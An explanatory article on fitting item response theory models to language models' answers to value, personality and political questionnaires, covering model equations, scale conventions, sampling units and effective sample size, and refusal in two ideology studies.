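# Item response theory models of language models' answers to value and choice questions

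## What does an item response model say about an answer to a value question?

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for answers to tests and questionnaires. An item response model explains each answer by the respondent's position on a hidden scale and the properties of the question. Psychologists and educational testers developed the theory in the mid-twentieth century to measure abilities such as arithmetic or reading, and the large international school assessments still use it to report their results. *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), a review of the statistical framework, lists personality, mental illness, quality of life and political voting among the theory's other applications.

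Researchers have recently begun applying item response models to language models, the systems behind chatbots, instead of people. Much of this work concerns benchmarks, collections of questions with correct answers. In that setting, as *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains, language models are the respondents, benchmark questions are the items, and correctness is the recorded answer. Researchers also fit the same equations to answers to questions about politics, values, personality and preferences, which have no correct answers. The hidden scale may then run from politically left to right, or from cautious to risk-seeking, and it is much less obvious what a language model's position on it means.

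### From a table of answers to a position on a scale

The data form a table with one row per respondent and one column per item, which is a question or statement with its answer options. The respondent is a person in older applications and, in newer ones, a language model, a set of the model's sampled answers, a variant of the prompt, or a persona the model plays. A cell holds 1 if the respondent agreed and 0 if not.

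The obvious way to summarize a row is to average it. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) treats averaging as a demanding measurement model, because it counts every item equally. Chen and colleagues point out that total scores work well when everybody answers the same items and poorly when they do not. If a language model declines the five most pointed statements in a political questionnaire, its average covers a milder set of statements than the average of a model that answers them all.

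A trait model replaces the average with an equation for each cell. The simplest is the one-parameter model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the respondent agrees with the item, θ (theta) is the respondent's trait position, b is the item's difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. P depends only on the difference θ − b. A respondent whose trait position equals the item's difficulty agrees with probability 0.5. The probability is 0.73 for a respondent one unit above the difficulty and 0.88 for one two units above. The curve of P against θ has the same S shape for every item, and b determines how far it is shifted left or right.

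Under this model, the number of items a respondent agrees with holds all the information about θ, so respondents who answered the same items are ranked in the same order as they would be by plain averaging. The model improves on averaging by placing items and respondents on one scale, making respondents who answered different items comparable, and giving each position a margin of error.

The two-parameter model lets the curves differ in steepness:

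P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the chance of agreement changes with trait position. For an item with b = 0, a respondent at θ = 1 agrees with probability 0.62 if a = 0.5 and 0.92 if a = 2.5. An answer to the steeper item is therefore much stronger evidence of whether the respondent is above or below zero.

Birnbaum (1968) showed in *Some Latent Trait Models*, the chapter that introduced this logistic form, that the sum of a row's answers, each multiplied by its item's discrimination, contains everything the row reveals about θ. Scoring this way can give very different results from averaging, as in an example with five invented items, all with b = 0.

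| Respondent | Item 1 (a = 2.5) | Item 2 (a = 2.5) | Item 3 (a = 0.5) | Item 4 (a = 0.5) | Item 5 (a = 0.5) | Average | Weighted sum | Most likely θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.6 |

B ranks ahead of A on the average, but A ranks well ahead of B under the two-parameter model. Which ranking to trust depends on whether the discriminations reflect the trait the questionnaire was meant to measure. The calculation can't settle this, because it gives more weight to items with high discrimination, whatever those items have in common.

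Birnbaum examined the correlation between each item and the total score on five multiple-choice tests, using a sample of 3,805 examinees. The correlations varied from item to item about five times as much as sampling error alone would produce. This is good evidence that items on ability tests taken by people differ enough in discrimination to matter, but for language models answering value items it is only a reason to check whether the same is true.

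Birnbaum multiplied the discrimination a by 1.7 to bring the logistic curve close to the older normal-distribution version. Some recent work on language models does the same, including *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026). A discrimination of 1 in that notation equals 1.7 in the equation above.

### Difficulty when no answer is correct

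In an arithmetic test, a difficult item is one that few examinees get right. Item response models keep the word "difficulty" for value items, although these have no right answer. The difficulty b of a value item is the trait position at which a respondent is as likely to agree with the item as not, so it measures how strong a stance agreement requires.

Suppose a higher θ means more support for redistribution. "The rich should pay somewhat more tax" might have b = −1.5, and "The state should abolish inheritance" might have b = 2. With a = 1.5 for both, a respondent at θ = 0 agrees with the first statement with probability 0.90 and with the second with probability 0.05. A high θ is no better than a low one. The difficulty b is estimated from the answers in the table, so if nearly all the respondents endorse the abolition of inheritance, that item gets a low difficulty, however radical it sounds.

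Papers differ in how they write the difficulty parameter. *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (Bürkner, 2019), a guide to fitting these models with free software, adds an "easiness" where others subtract a difficulty. Chen and colleagues write the two-parameter model with an intercept d, which equals −ab. The fits are equivalent, but a reader comparing published tables has to check which sign convention each one uses.

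Both equations also assume that the probability of agreeing with each item rises with the respondent's position, θ. This is close to common sense for arithmetic, but it can fail for attitudes, because somebody may reject a moderate statement for not going far enough.

### More than two answer options

Many value questionnaires offer ordered options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The graded response model extends the two-parameter model to such answers. Samejima proposed it in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores* (1969) for partly solved reasoning problems, and noted that it also suits attitude questions, whose options express how favorable a respondent is to a statement.

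Number the options 0, 1, 2 and so on up to m. The item then has m difficulties, usually called thresholds, in rising order: b₁, b₂, up to b_m. For each threshold the model has a two-parameter curve that gives the probability of choosing option k or anything above it:

P*(k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

All the curves of one item share the same discrimination a. The probability of choosing exactly option k is the difference between neighboring curves:

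P(k) = P*(k) − P*(k + 1)

By definition, P*(0) is 1, since every answer is at least the lowest option, and P*(m + 1) is 0. With only two options, the formula reduces to the two-parameter model.

For an item with four options, a = 1.5 and thresholds −1, 0 and 1.2, a respondent at θ = 0.5 chooses at least "disagree" with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5 × 1.5)), or 0.905. The probability of at least "agree" is 0.679, and that of "strongly agree" is 0.259. Subtraction gives about 0.10 for "strongly disagree", 0.23 for "disagree", 0.42 for "agree" and 0.26 for "strongly agree" (these sum to 1.01 because of rounding). For a respondent at θ = 2, "strongly agree" rises to 0.77 and "agree" falls to 0.18. As θ increases, the probability of "strongly disagree" always falls, that of "strongly agree" always rises, and those of the two middle options rise and then fall.

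The model allows only one discrimination per item, and Samejima acknowledged that this restriction can fail. She tried the model on reasoning items answered by 883 junior high school students near Tokyo. Of the three items she presented in detail, it fitted two fairly well and one badly, and she suspected that the badly fitting item required several different kinds of reasoning in sequence. An attitude item could fail in a similar way if respondents use one option for a separate purpose. For example, the item response model cannot distinguish a language model that picks "neutral" to avoid taking sides from one that holds a mild view. Forced choices between two statements have no ordered options, so they call for comparative models, which date back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's work in 1927.

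### Reverse-worded items

Questionnaire designers usually word some items against the direction of the scale. On a scale of support for redistribution, for example, agreeing with "Taxes on high incomes are already too high" indicates a low position. Before fitting the model, analysts recode these items so that a higher number indicates a higher position on every item. They swap 0 and 1 on two-option items, and replace the answer x with 6 − x on items scored 1 to 5. Without recoding, the reversed items would have negative estimated discriminations.

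Researchers mix forward-worded and reverse-worded items to separate what respondents think from a habit of agreeing. A respondent with no leaning either way might still answer 4 out of 5 to everything. If all the items are forward-worded, the average is 4, which looks like moderate conviction. If half are reverse-worded, the answers to those items are recoded as 2, and the average is 3, the midpoint of the scale.

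This precaution matters more with language models than with people. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) compares the answers of 56 language models and 20,993 people to a 300-item personality inventory. The models were asked each item in a fresh context. For each respondent, the paper averages the answers to the forward-worded items and, separately, the unrecoded answers to the reverse-worded items, then correlates the two averages. A trait should push these averages in opposite directions, making the correlation negative. For the five personality traits, the correlations were between −0.69 and −0.82 in people but between +0.61 and +0.81 in the language models. The paper attributes 81 to 90 percent of the variation between language models to a general lean toward one end of the answer scale, compared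 with 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people.

Meyer and colleagues studied personality and risk-taking, so the percentages need not hold for political items, but the danger for an item response model isn't limited to those topics. On instruments with nearly all items worded in one direction, the language models' answers were highly consistent, with Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of internal consistency, between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the correlation between items fell to about zero. A trait model fitted to answers from the one-directional instruments could produce steep discriminations and a clear ranking of language models by how readily they say yes.

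### Zero, unit and direction

The answers alone do not determine the scale's zero, unit or direction. Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, and so every predicted probability. The predictions also stay the same if every θ and every b is doubled and every a is halved, or if the signs of all three are switched. Political scientists faced the same ambiguity when they used logistic models to place legislators and Supreme Court justices on a scale by their votes. *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation* (Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues, 2005) examines the pitfalls of this practice.

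Analysts therefore have to choose the scale's zero, unit and direction. Most set the mean of the trait positions to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. To set the direction, they require positive discriminations after recoding or decide in advance which side a well-known respondent is on. In the one-parameter model, fixing the shared discrimination at 1 already sets the unit. Takayama and Shimizu describe the alternative of tying the zero and unit to the item parameters or to a reference group of respondents.

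These choices don't affect the model's fit, but they change what the numbers mean. Under the usual convention, θ = 0 is the average of the respondents in the table, not the political center of any country, and adding ten new language models moves it. An item's discrimination also depends on which respondents are in the table. Suppose an item has a = 2 in a table of varied personas, and the respondents in a second table differ half as much. If the analyst sets the standard deviation to 1 in both tables, the same item has a = 1 in the second.

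Samejima added that we can rank A above B and B above C, but we cannot say that the first gap is larger than the second without some outside criterion, because any stretching of the scale that preserves the order is equally defensible. According to Birnbaum, the analyst can pick any rising curve for a single item and let it define the scale by convention. After that choice, the curves of all the other items are matters of fact, so the data can contradict the model.

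### Local independence and precision

All these models combine the items of a row by relying on local independence, which means that the answers to different items are unrelated once trait position is fixed. If a respondent at some θ agrees with one item with probability 0.7 and with another with probability 0.6, the probability of agreeing with both is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Answers may still correlate strongly across the whole table because respondents differ in θ, but under local independence those differences account for the entire correlation. Sijtsma and Junker (2006), in *Item Response Theory*, a history of the field, explain the assumption in terms of prediction, saying that once θ is known, the other answers don't help predict the next one.

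Local independence is a strong condition. It fails when respondents learn as they go, when a few items call for special knowledge, or when several items refer to the same passage of text. A language model's answers could easily violate it if the model sees its earlier answers in the same context, or if items share a sentence frame. Psychometricians have developed tests for such violations.

Local independence is what allows the precision of a questionnaire to be added up item by item. Item information measures how much an item narrows the estimate of trait position at a given point on the scale. For any item with two answers it is

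I(θ) = (P′)² / (P(1 − P))

where P′ is the slope of the item's curve at θ. The numerator is large where a small change in position makes a large change in the chance of agreement. The denominator is the variance of a single yes-or-no answer, the noise against which that change has to show. In the two-parameter model the slope is P′ = aP(1 − P). Substituting it gives a²P²(1 − P)² over P(1 − P), which simplifies to

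I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

Information thus grows with the square of discrimination, and it peaks where P = 0.5, at θ = b. At θ = 0, an item with a = 2.5 and b = 0 has information 1.56, twenty-five times the 0.06 of an item with a = 0.5 and the same b. The first item is more informative only near θ = b. At θ = 2, nearly every respondent agrees with it, so its information falls to 0.042, slightly below the second item's 0.049.

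The information of a questionnaire is the sum of the information of its items, and the standard error of a respondent's estimated position is approximately one divided by the square root of that sum. Twenty items with a = 1.5 and b = 0 give a standard error of 0.30 at θ = 0 and 0.70 at θ = 2. A questionnaire of mild statements cannot distinguish a firm partisan from an extreme one, however many respondents take it. The approximation improves as the number of items grows, but it assumes local independence. If ten of the twenty items are rewordings of the other ten, the formula still treats all twenty as independent, so the reported error is too small.

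### Estimation

The fitting program must estimate the trait positions and the item parameters together, using only the table of answers. The direct approach is to choose the values that make the observed answers most probable. Sijtsma and Junker explain that statisticians distrust this approach because each new respondent adds another unknown θ, and the item estimates can stay inaccurate even as the table grows. The usual remedy is marginal likelihood. The analyst assumes that the trait positions come from some distribution, typically a bell curve, and averages over it, which leaves only the item parameters and the shape of the distribution to estimate. The analyst then estimates the individual positions.

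Bayesian fitting gives every unknown a prior distribution, which describes which values are plausible before seeing the data. For the item easiness in a one-parameter model, Bürkner gives the example of a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, which is wide enough to rule out only absurd values. He prefers priors whose width is estimated from the data and which pull extreme estimates toward the common mean. The fitting produces a range of credible values for each parameter.

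Priors carry more weight when there are few respondents, as is the case with language models. Takayama and Shimizu warn that item parameters estimated from tens or hundreds of distinct language models can be far less precise than those from large human samples, and that asking the same language model again may reduce noise but does not add independent respondents. A high discrimination estimate from thirty respondents may be due in large part to the prior, so it is worth refitting with a different one.

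### The answer as a draw

With human respondents, the probability P can describe a group rather than any one person. Birnbaum defined it for a randomly selected examinee at a given position, so P = 0.7 can mean that seven in ten such people always agree and the other three never do. A language model's answer, by contrast, involves chance each time. From the prompt and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws from that distribution. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. If "agree" has probability 0.73 and "disagree" 0.27 at temperature 1, "agree" has 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and 0.62 at temperature 2, and at temperature zero the software takes the likelier word. Changing the prompt changes the probabilities the model computes. When the prompt requires an immediate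 answer, researchers can sometimes read the option probabilities directly, as Takayama and Shimizu describe. They cannot do this with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps first, because the answer then depends on which steps were sampled. Some variation remains even at temperature zero. Takayama and Shimizu cite a test in which identical queries to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo returned varying probabilities at that setting. A 1 in the table therefore records one draw, for one prompt at one temperature, and the next run may put a 0 in the same cell.

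## Who is the respondent: a model, a sampled answer, a prompt or a persona?

In a survey of people, each row of the answer table represents one person, and the analyst seldom has to think about it. A language model can answer the same questionnaire many times, under different wordings and in different personas, so a row could represent a single run, a wording or a persona. The choice matters because an item response model represents consistent differences between rows as differences in trait position.

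### Four ways to fill the rows

The design closest to a human survey gives each language model one row in the response table. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) does this with 43 models, which responded to bills, court cases and survey questions in an assigned role, such as that of a US voter. Trait positions in such a table describe how models differ from one another, and some of these differences are quite reproducible. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered 35 statements that occur in more than one questionnaire. The models' average answers in one setting correlated at 0.915 with their averages in the other. The political study set the temperature to zero to get stable answers. The drawback is that a model that would agree with probability 0.51 gets a 1, the same as a model that would agree with probability 0.99.

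Researchers can also treat each run as a separate respondent. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, collected 401 answer sets from each of three OpenAI models to match their 401 human participants. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) calls its 60 runs per model "LLM-participants". *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024) fitted an item response model to repeated promptings and reported a spread of abilities where earlier work had given a single score. If the model, prompt and settings are the same for every run, any differences in the estimated trait are sampling noise. Peereboom and colleagues assumed that a language model is like a population from which each run draws a member, and they recognized that their design depended on this assumption. If a model is instead like one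 individual, its runs can't be used to validate a questionnaire.

A row can also stand for a prompt. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, put benchmark questions to one language model through many prompt templates. They used the one-parameter equation with θ for the template and b for the question, along with extensions that predict both from known features. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the method estimates how accuracy varies across 100 templates using only as many evaluations as it takes to run two of them in full. If the same design were applied to value items, θ would measure how far a wording shifts the model's answers toward one side.

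Finally, the rows can be personas. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) collected about 65,000 questionnaires from 37 models answering from profile cards. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) told models to answer as a person who is, for example, "obeying all rules and laws". They took these phrases from another questionnaire that covers the same 19 values as the one the models answered. The trait variation in such a table comes largely from the descriptions the researchers supplied, so a good fit shows mainly that the model can keep to a description.

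Suppose all four tables hold answers to a questionnaire about redistribution. The fitting program's output would look the same whether a trait position of 1 belonged to a model that supports redistribution more than other models do, a run that happened to contain more supportive answers than usual, a wording that nudges the model toward support, or a character the prompt describes as a socialist.

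### Prompt variants as items

Wording can also go into the columns. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, studied language models that grade texts and images. In their tables each row is a thing to be graded, θ is its quality, and the items are four versions of the grading prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with synonyms for a few verbs and adjectives. For prompt version p and graded object j, the graded response model becomes

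P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_p(θ_j − b_pk)))

A change of wording now alters the discrimination a_p and the thresholds b_pk, but not θ_j. All the answers in one table come from the language model under study, so the model is neither a row nor a column.

Choi and colleagues fitted such models for seven graders on a range of criteria, using scores given under four wordings of the prompt, and calculated two numbers for each fit. One measures how much the spread of quality among objects with the same score changes from one wording to another, and they accept values below 0.1. The other, marginal reliability, is the share of variation in estimated quality that isn't estimation error, and they want it above 0.7. When OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the relevance of summaries, the values were 0.05 and 0.92. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded images, its reliability was 0.92 or higher on every criterion,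 but the prompt measure was at least 1.0. So a model can separate images with little estimation error while trivial edits to the prompt change how it uses the scale. Their quality variable, θ, is whatever an object's four scores have in common, including any quirk the grader shows under all four wordings.

A value questionnaire could use the same arrangement, with language models in the rows and each wording of a statement as a separate item. Sensitivity to wording would then appear as different difficulties for different wordings of the same statement. However, answers to near-identical items are unlikely to be locally independent.

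### Why one model's repeated answers contain no trait

Now take the design in which every run has a row, and suppose that one model answers each item in a fresh context, with the prompt and temperature fixed. It agrees with item 1 with probability p₁ and with item 2 with probability p₂. Nothing from one context reaches the other, so the two draws are independent and the model agrees with both items with probability p₁p₂. The covariance of two yes-or-no answers is the probability of agreeing with both, minus the product of the separate probabilities:

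Cov(X₁, X₂) = p₁p₂ − p₁p₂ = 0

This holds for every pair of items. It also holds for models that reason at length before answering, as long as the reasoning stays in its own context.

An item response model estimates a trait from correlations, across rows, between answers to different items. Here there are no such correlations, so the best estimate of the variance of θ is zero. If the analyst has fixed that variance at 1, the discriminations are zero instead. The rows are arbitrary because run 17's answers to items 1 and 2 share only a label, and shuffling each column separately would produce an equally good data set.

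In practice this result can be hard to see because the rows still get different scores. If a model agrees with each of twenty items with probability 0.5, about 96 percent of its runs will contain between 6 and 14 agreements. Estimating a position for each run separately, in a one-parameter model with every b at 0, would spread these runs from −0.85 to 0.85, and all of that spread is noise. Chance also produces correlations between items. With 400 runs and 60 items, roughly 80 of the 1,770 item pairs will correlate more strongly than ±0.1. A Bayesian fit whose prior allows only positive discriminations will return a trait scale even from data like these.

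*Beyond the Singular* (2025), a paper on repeated sampling in benchmarks, draws a related conclusion from the one-parameter formula itself. With one model held fixed, the formula only restates each item's answer probability. If the model agrees with three items at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and the analyst sets θ to 0, the difficulties are −2.20, −0.41 and 0.85. Some set of difficulties would reproduce any other three probabilities exactly, so the fit does not test the formula.

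Covariance appears as soon as the table contains a second model with different probabilities.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A agrees with probability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Model B agrees with probability | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Equal mixture of A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The items are uncorrelated within A's rows and within B's, so any correlation in the pooled table comes entirely from the difference between the two models. In the pooled table, the share of rows that agree with both item 1 and item 2 is the average of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, which is 0.29. If the items were independent, the share would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The covariance is therefore 0.04, and dividing by the variance of each item, 0.25, gives a correlation of 0.16. For items 1 and 3, the share is the average of 0.27 and 0.07, which is 0.17, so the covariance is −0.08 and the correlation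 is −0.32. Items 2 and 3 have a correlation of −0.08.

The same reasoning applies to any number of models. When every answer comes from a fresh context at a fixed prompt, the covariance between two items in the pooled table equals the covariance, across models, of the probabilities of agreeing with those items, and variation between runs of the same model adds nothing to it.

A two-parameter IRT model fits the pooled table perfectly. With A at θ = 1, B at θ = −1, item 3 reversed and every b at 0, discriminations of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.85 reproduce all six probabilities. The perfect fit is not evidence for a trait, because a two-parameter model can fit any two language models' answer probabilities on any set of items, just as a straight line can pass through any two points. The correlations also depend on how many runs each model contributes. If A supplies 90 percent of the rows, the correlation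 of 0.16 falls to 0.08 and the correlation of −0.32 shrinks to −0.16, although neither model has changed.

A table's rows can mix different respondents without the analyst noticing. If the provider updates a model halfway through data collection, the table holds answers from two models under one name. Varying the temperature has a similar effect, and Peereboom and colleagues drew a new temperature between 0 and 1 for almost every run. If a model endorses each of two items with probability 0.73 at temperature 1, it endorses each with probability 0.88 at temperature 0.5. In a table with half its rows at each setting, the temperature difference alone produces a small correlation between the items, about 0.04.

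### Answering the whole questionnaire in one context

Many researchers put all the items into a single context, partly because it is cheaper. Each answer then becomes part of the model's input for the next one, and the proof of zero covariance no longer applies. Suppose a model agrees with the first item half the time, and agrees with each later item with probability 0.7 if it agreed with the previous one and 0.3 if it disagreed. It still agrees with each item in half the runs, but because chance variation in one answer now affects the answers after it, neighboring items correlate at 0.4 and items two places apart at 0.16.

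These runs would differ consistently, so a trait model fitted to them would find a trait, but the consistency arises during the questionnaire, whereas a person has an attitude before starting it. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) argues that a model's agreement with its own earlier replies can result from how it continues text and need not be evidence of an underlying trait. Shuffling the items differently in each run is a partial check. If each answer influences the next, items will correlate most when they are adjacent, whereas position won't matter if the disposition was present from the start. The check is only partial because a model that settles into a character after a few answers and keeps to it will also produce more even correlations. Only a comparison with answers given in fresh contexts will show where those correlations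 came from.

The available evidence suggests that a shared context does not reliably produce human-like traits. Peereboom and colleagues put whole questionnaires into the prompt and applied factor analysis, which, like item response modeling, looks for hidden traits behind correlated answers. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made the analysis impossible. On a 42-item questionnaire about traits such as psychopathy, the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 failed a preliminary check for the correlations that factor analysis needs. On a 60-item general personality questionnaire, the expected six-trait model gave impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4. The same six-trait model fitted the human answers, though only moderately well.

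Rozen and colleagues also asked all 57 of their items in one context, 300 times per prompt. With no persona, the six models tended either to barely vary their answers or to answer inconsistently about the same value. When the prompt named a value for the model to care about, the pattern of correlations was much closer to the human one, and the measured mismatch fell from between 0.42 and 0.92 to between 0.10 and 0.23. A persona is a common cause of all the answers in a row of the data, so the answers would covary even if each item were asked in a fresh context. For two of the models, the researchers compared presenting the items all at once with presenting them one after another, and neither was consistently closer to the human data. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may carry more over from one answer to the next.

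### How many respondents are there?

When one prompt and fresh contexts are used throughout, all the information about a trait lies in the differences between models. More runs do not add models. A fitting program that receives 630 rows will nevertheless calculate its margins of error for 630 respondents, unless the analyst instructs it otherwise. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for samples that come in clusters:

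effective sample size = n / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of rows, R is the number of runs per model, and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in row scores that lies between models. The formula can be derived by setting the total variance of a row's score to 1. Averaging R runs of one model reduces the variance within the model from 1 − ρ to (1 − ρ)/R, but the variance between models remains ρ. Dividing the sum of these two variances by the number of models, n/R, gives the variance of the overall average. The effective sample size is the number of independent rows whose average would have the same variance.

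Six models with 105 answer sets each give 630 rows. If the correlation ρ between answer sets from the same model is 0.9, the effective sample size is 630 / (1 + 104 × 0.9), or about 6.7 respondents. One answer set per model would give six, so the other 624 add less than one respondent, and collecting more from the same models would leave the total at about 6.7. If ρ were 0.1, the 630 rows would count as about 55 respondents, so ρ is worth estimating rather than guessing. Six is a realistic number of models, and *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), an item response study of political statements, used that many.

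The formula is exact for an average score when every model has the same number of runs. For discriminations, which depend on how the models' answers vary together, it only roughly indicates the size of the problem. A correlation of 0.5 between two items has a 95 percent interval from 0.44 to 0.56 when estimated from 630 independent respondents, and from about −0.5 to 0.9 with only six.

Methodologists warn against treating repeated answers from one model as separate respondents. Lin gives the example of a study that analyzes 1,000 completions at temperature 1 as 1,000 participants and obtains confidence intervals that are far too narrow. Lin notes that completions in fresh contexts may well be independent draws from one model's output distribution, but they are not independent in the way different people are. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*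 (2026) gives a similar warning about repeated runs. It gave each model a 62-item political questionnaire four times in each of three languages and averaged the four runs before calculating a position.

The most detailed advice is in a companion guide, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026), which tells researchers to decide in advance which unit they are sampling independently. This is the model when comparing models, the prompt when studying wordings, and the run when testing one model's stability. Four hundred runs of GPT-4 are therefore a reasonably large sample for a claim about GPT-4 under that prompt, but they count as only one observation for a claim about language models in general. Where the model is the unit, the simplest remedy is to average each model's runs. Multilevel models, which estimate the variation between and within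 language models together, need roughly 20 or more language models to give stable variance estimates. With fewer than five, the guide recommends treating the results as descriptions of those models only. It also asks researchers to report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation so that readers can do the calculation above.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, follows this approach with factor analysis. Each of 25 models answered 300 items about its own behavior 30 times, with every item in a fresh conversation. Contreras derived the factors from half the runs, 15 per model, and weighted each run by 1/15 so that the 375 runs counted as 25 respondents. This amounts to setting ρ to 1. This analysis found five factors, and a second analysis, of each model's average answers, found almost the same ones,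 with a similarity of at least 0.99 on an index where 1 means identical. The zero-covariance result predicts this agreement, since the separate runs added no information about traits to the averages.

Even 25 may overstate the number of independent respondents, because the models came from 17 developers and models from one company are likely to share training data and methods. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the similarity for the factor called verbosity dropped to 0.61, so much of that factor had depended on those four.

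### What extra samples are good for

Repeated runs improve the estimate of each model's answer probabilities. If a model has a 0.6 probability of agreeing with an item, the standard error of the observed proportion is 0.10 after 25 runs and 0.05 after 100. For the seven of Contreras's models whose option probabilities were available, the average of 30 sampled answers correlated at 0.999 with the expected answer calculated from those probabilities.

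This precision helps an analyst who is comparing models. On item 2 of the worked example, A agrees with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. With one answer from each, the analyst ranks them correctly 36 percent of the time, ranks them wrongly 16 percent, and sees a tie the other 48 percent. With 100 answers from each, the chance of the wrong order is about 0.2 percent. Averaging removes noise that would otherwise hide real differences between models and weaken the correlations between items.

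Analysts can choose the number of runs based on the precision they need. Lin's guide suggests sampling until the 95 percent interval for a model's mean score is narrow enough, for example within 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale. That takes about 16 runs if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, and about 62 if it is 0.8. The gains from further runs shrink quickly. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, which fitted models of ratings and choices, compared 30 runs per model with 60 and found that standard errors were about √2 times larger with 30, as theory predicts. But the errors were already so small that doubling the runs reduced them by a median of only 0.5 percent of the parameter's value. For estimating a trait across models, the money would be better spent on testing another model than on more runs.

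## What have these models found on political questions?

Researchers who fit item response models to political answers have to decide which respondents to include. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Jasmin Wachter and colleagues included only language models, some of which they had trained to lean left or right. They concluded that ordinary chatbots mostly avoid political positions. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Nouar Aldahoul and colleagues included American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters alongside language models. They found that chatbots answering survey questions side with the Democrats, and are often further left than the average strong Democrat. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams asked for answers in different ways and treated refusals differently.

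### Refusal as a separate response process

Wachter and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) a left-leaning and a right-leaning version each of OpenAI's ChatGPT 3.5 and Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B, which gave them six models including the originals. They also gave the tuned versions a standing instruction to reflect progressive or conservative values, while the instruction for the originals mentioned only a conversational assistant.

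The 105 items cover subjects such as taxes, abortion, guns and pensions. The researchers asked each model how much it agreed with a statement and let it reply in its own words. Another language model, Mistral Small, then sorted the replies into "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree", "strongly disagree" and "prefer not to answer". Every model answered every item 105 times because the researchers followed a rule of thumb of at least five respondents per item. Repeated runs of the same model don't meet the rule's assumption that respondents are independent.

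The fit has two stages. The first applies the two-parameter model to whether the respondent answered, regardless of the answer's content, so θ is the respondent's tendency to refuse. Only respondents that refuse nearly everything will refuse an item with a high b. The published formula has exp(x) / (1 − exp(x)), where x = a(θ − b), but the standard model has a plus sign in the denominator. With a minus sign, the expression is infinite at θ = b and negative above it, so it cannot be a probability. This looks like a misprint, since the researchers fitted the model with mirt, a standard software package.

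| Model | Original refuses | Left-tuned version refuses | Right-tuned version refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

The left-tuned and right-tuned versions of ChatGPT are close together on this scale, so it measures reluctance to answer rather than political direction. The scale mostly reflects differences among the six models, whose refusal rates alone account for about 60 percent of the variance in whether a given reply was a refusal. The item with the highest discrimination asks whether government should put economic growth ahead of economic equality, so refusing it is the best single sign that a respondent will refuse the others. The data cannot show whether the fine-tuning or the standing instruction removed the refusals, because the tuned versions had both.

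### The generalized partial credit model

For the replies that did take a side, Wachter and colleagues used the generalized partial credit model, which the psychometrician Eiji Muraki introduced in 1992. Like the graded response model, it handles ordered options and gives each item one discrimination, but it compares neighboring options. Among respondents who choose either option k − 1 or option k, the probability of choosing k follows a two-parameter curve:

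P(k, given k − 1 or k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

These comparisons determine the probabilities of all the options. The lowest option has a weight of 1, and each step up multiplies the weight by exp(a(θ − b_k)). Each option's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

The item from the earlier graded response example has a = 1.5 and thresholds −1, 0 and 1.2. For a respondent at θ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 9.49, 20.09 and 7.03, which sum to 37.6. Dividing each weight by the sum gives probabilities of 0.03 for "strongly disagree", 0.25 for "disagree", 0.53 for "agree" and 0.19 for "strongly agree". The graded response model gave 0.10, 0.23, 0.42 and 0.26 from the same numbers, so thresholds from the two models are not interchangeable.

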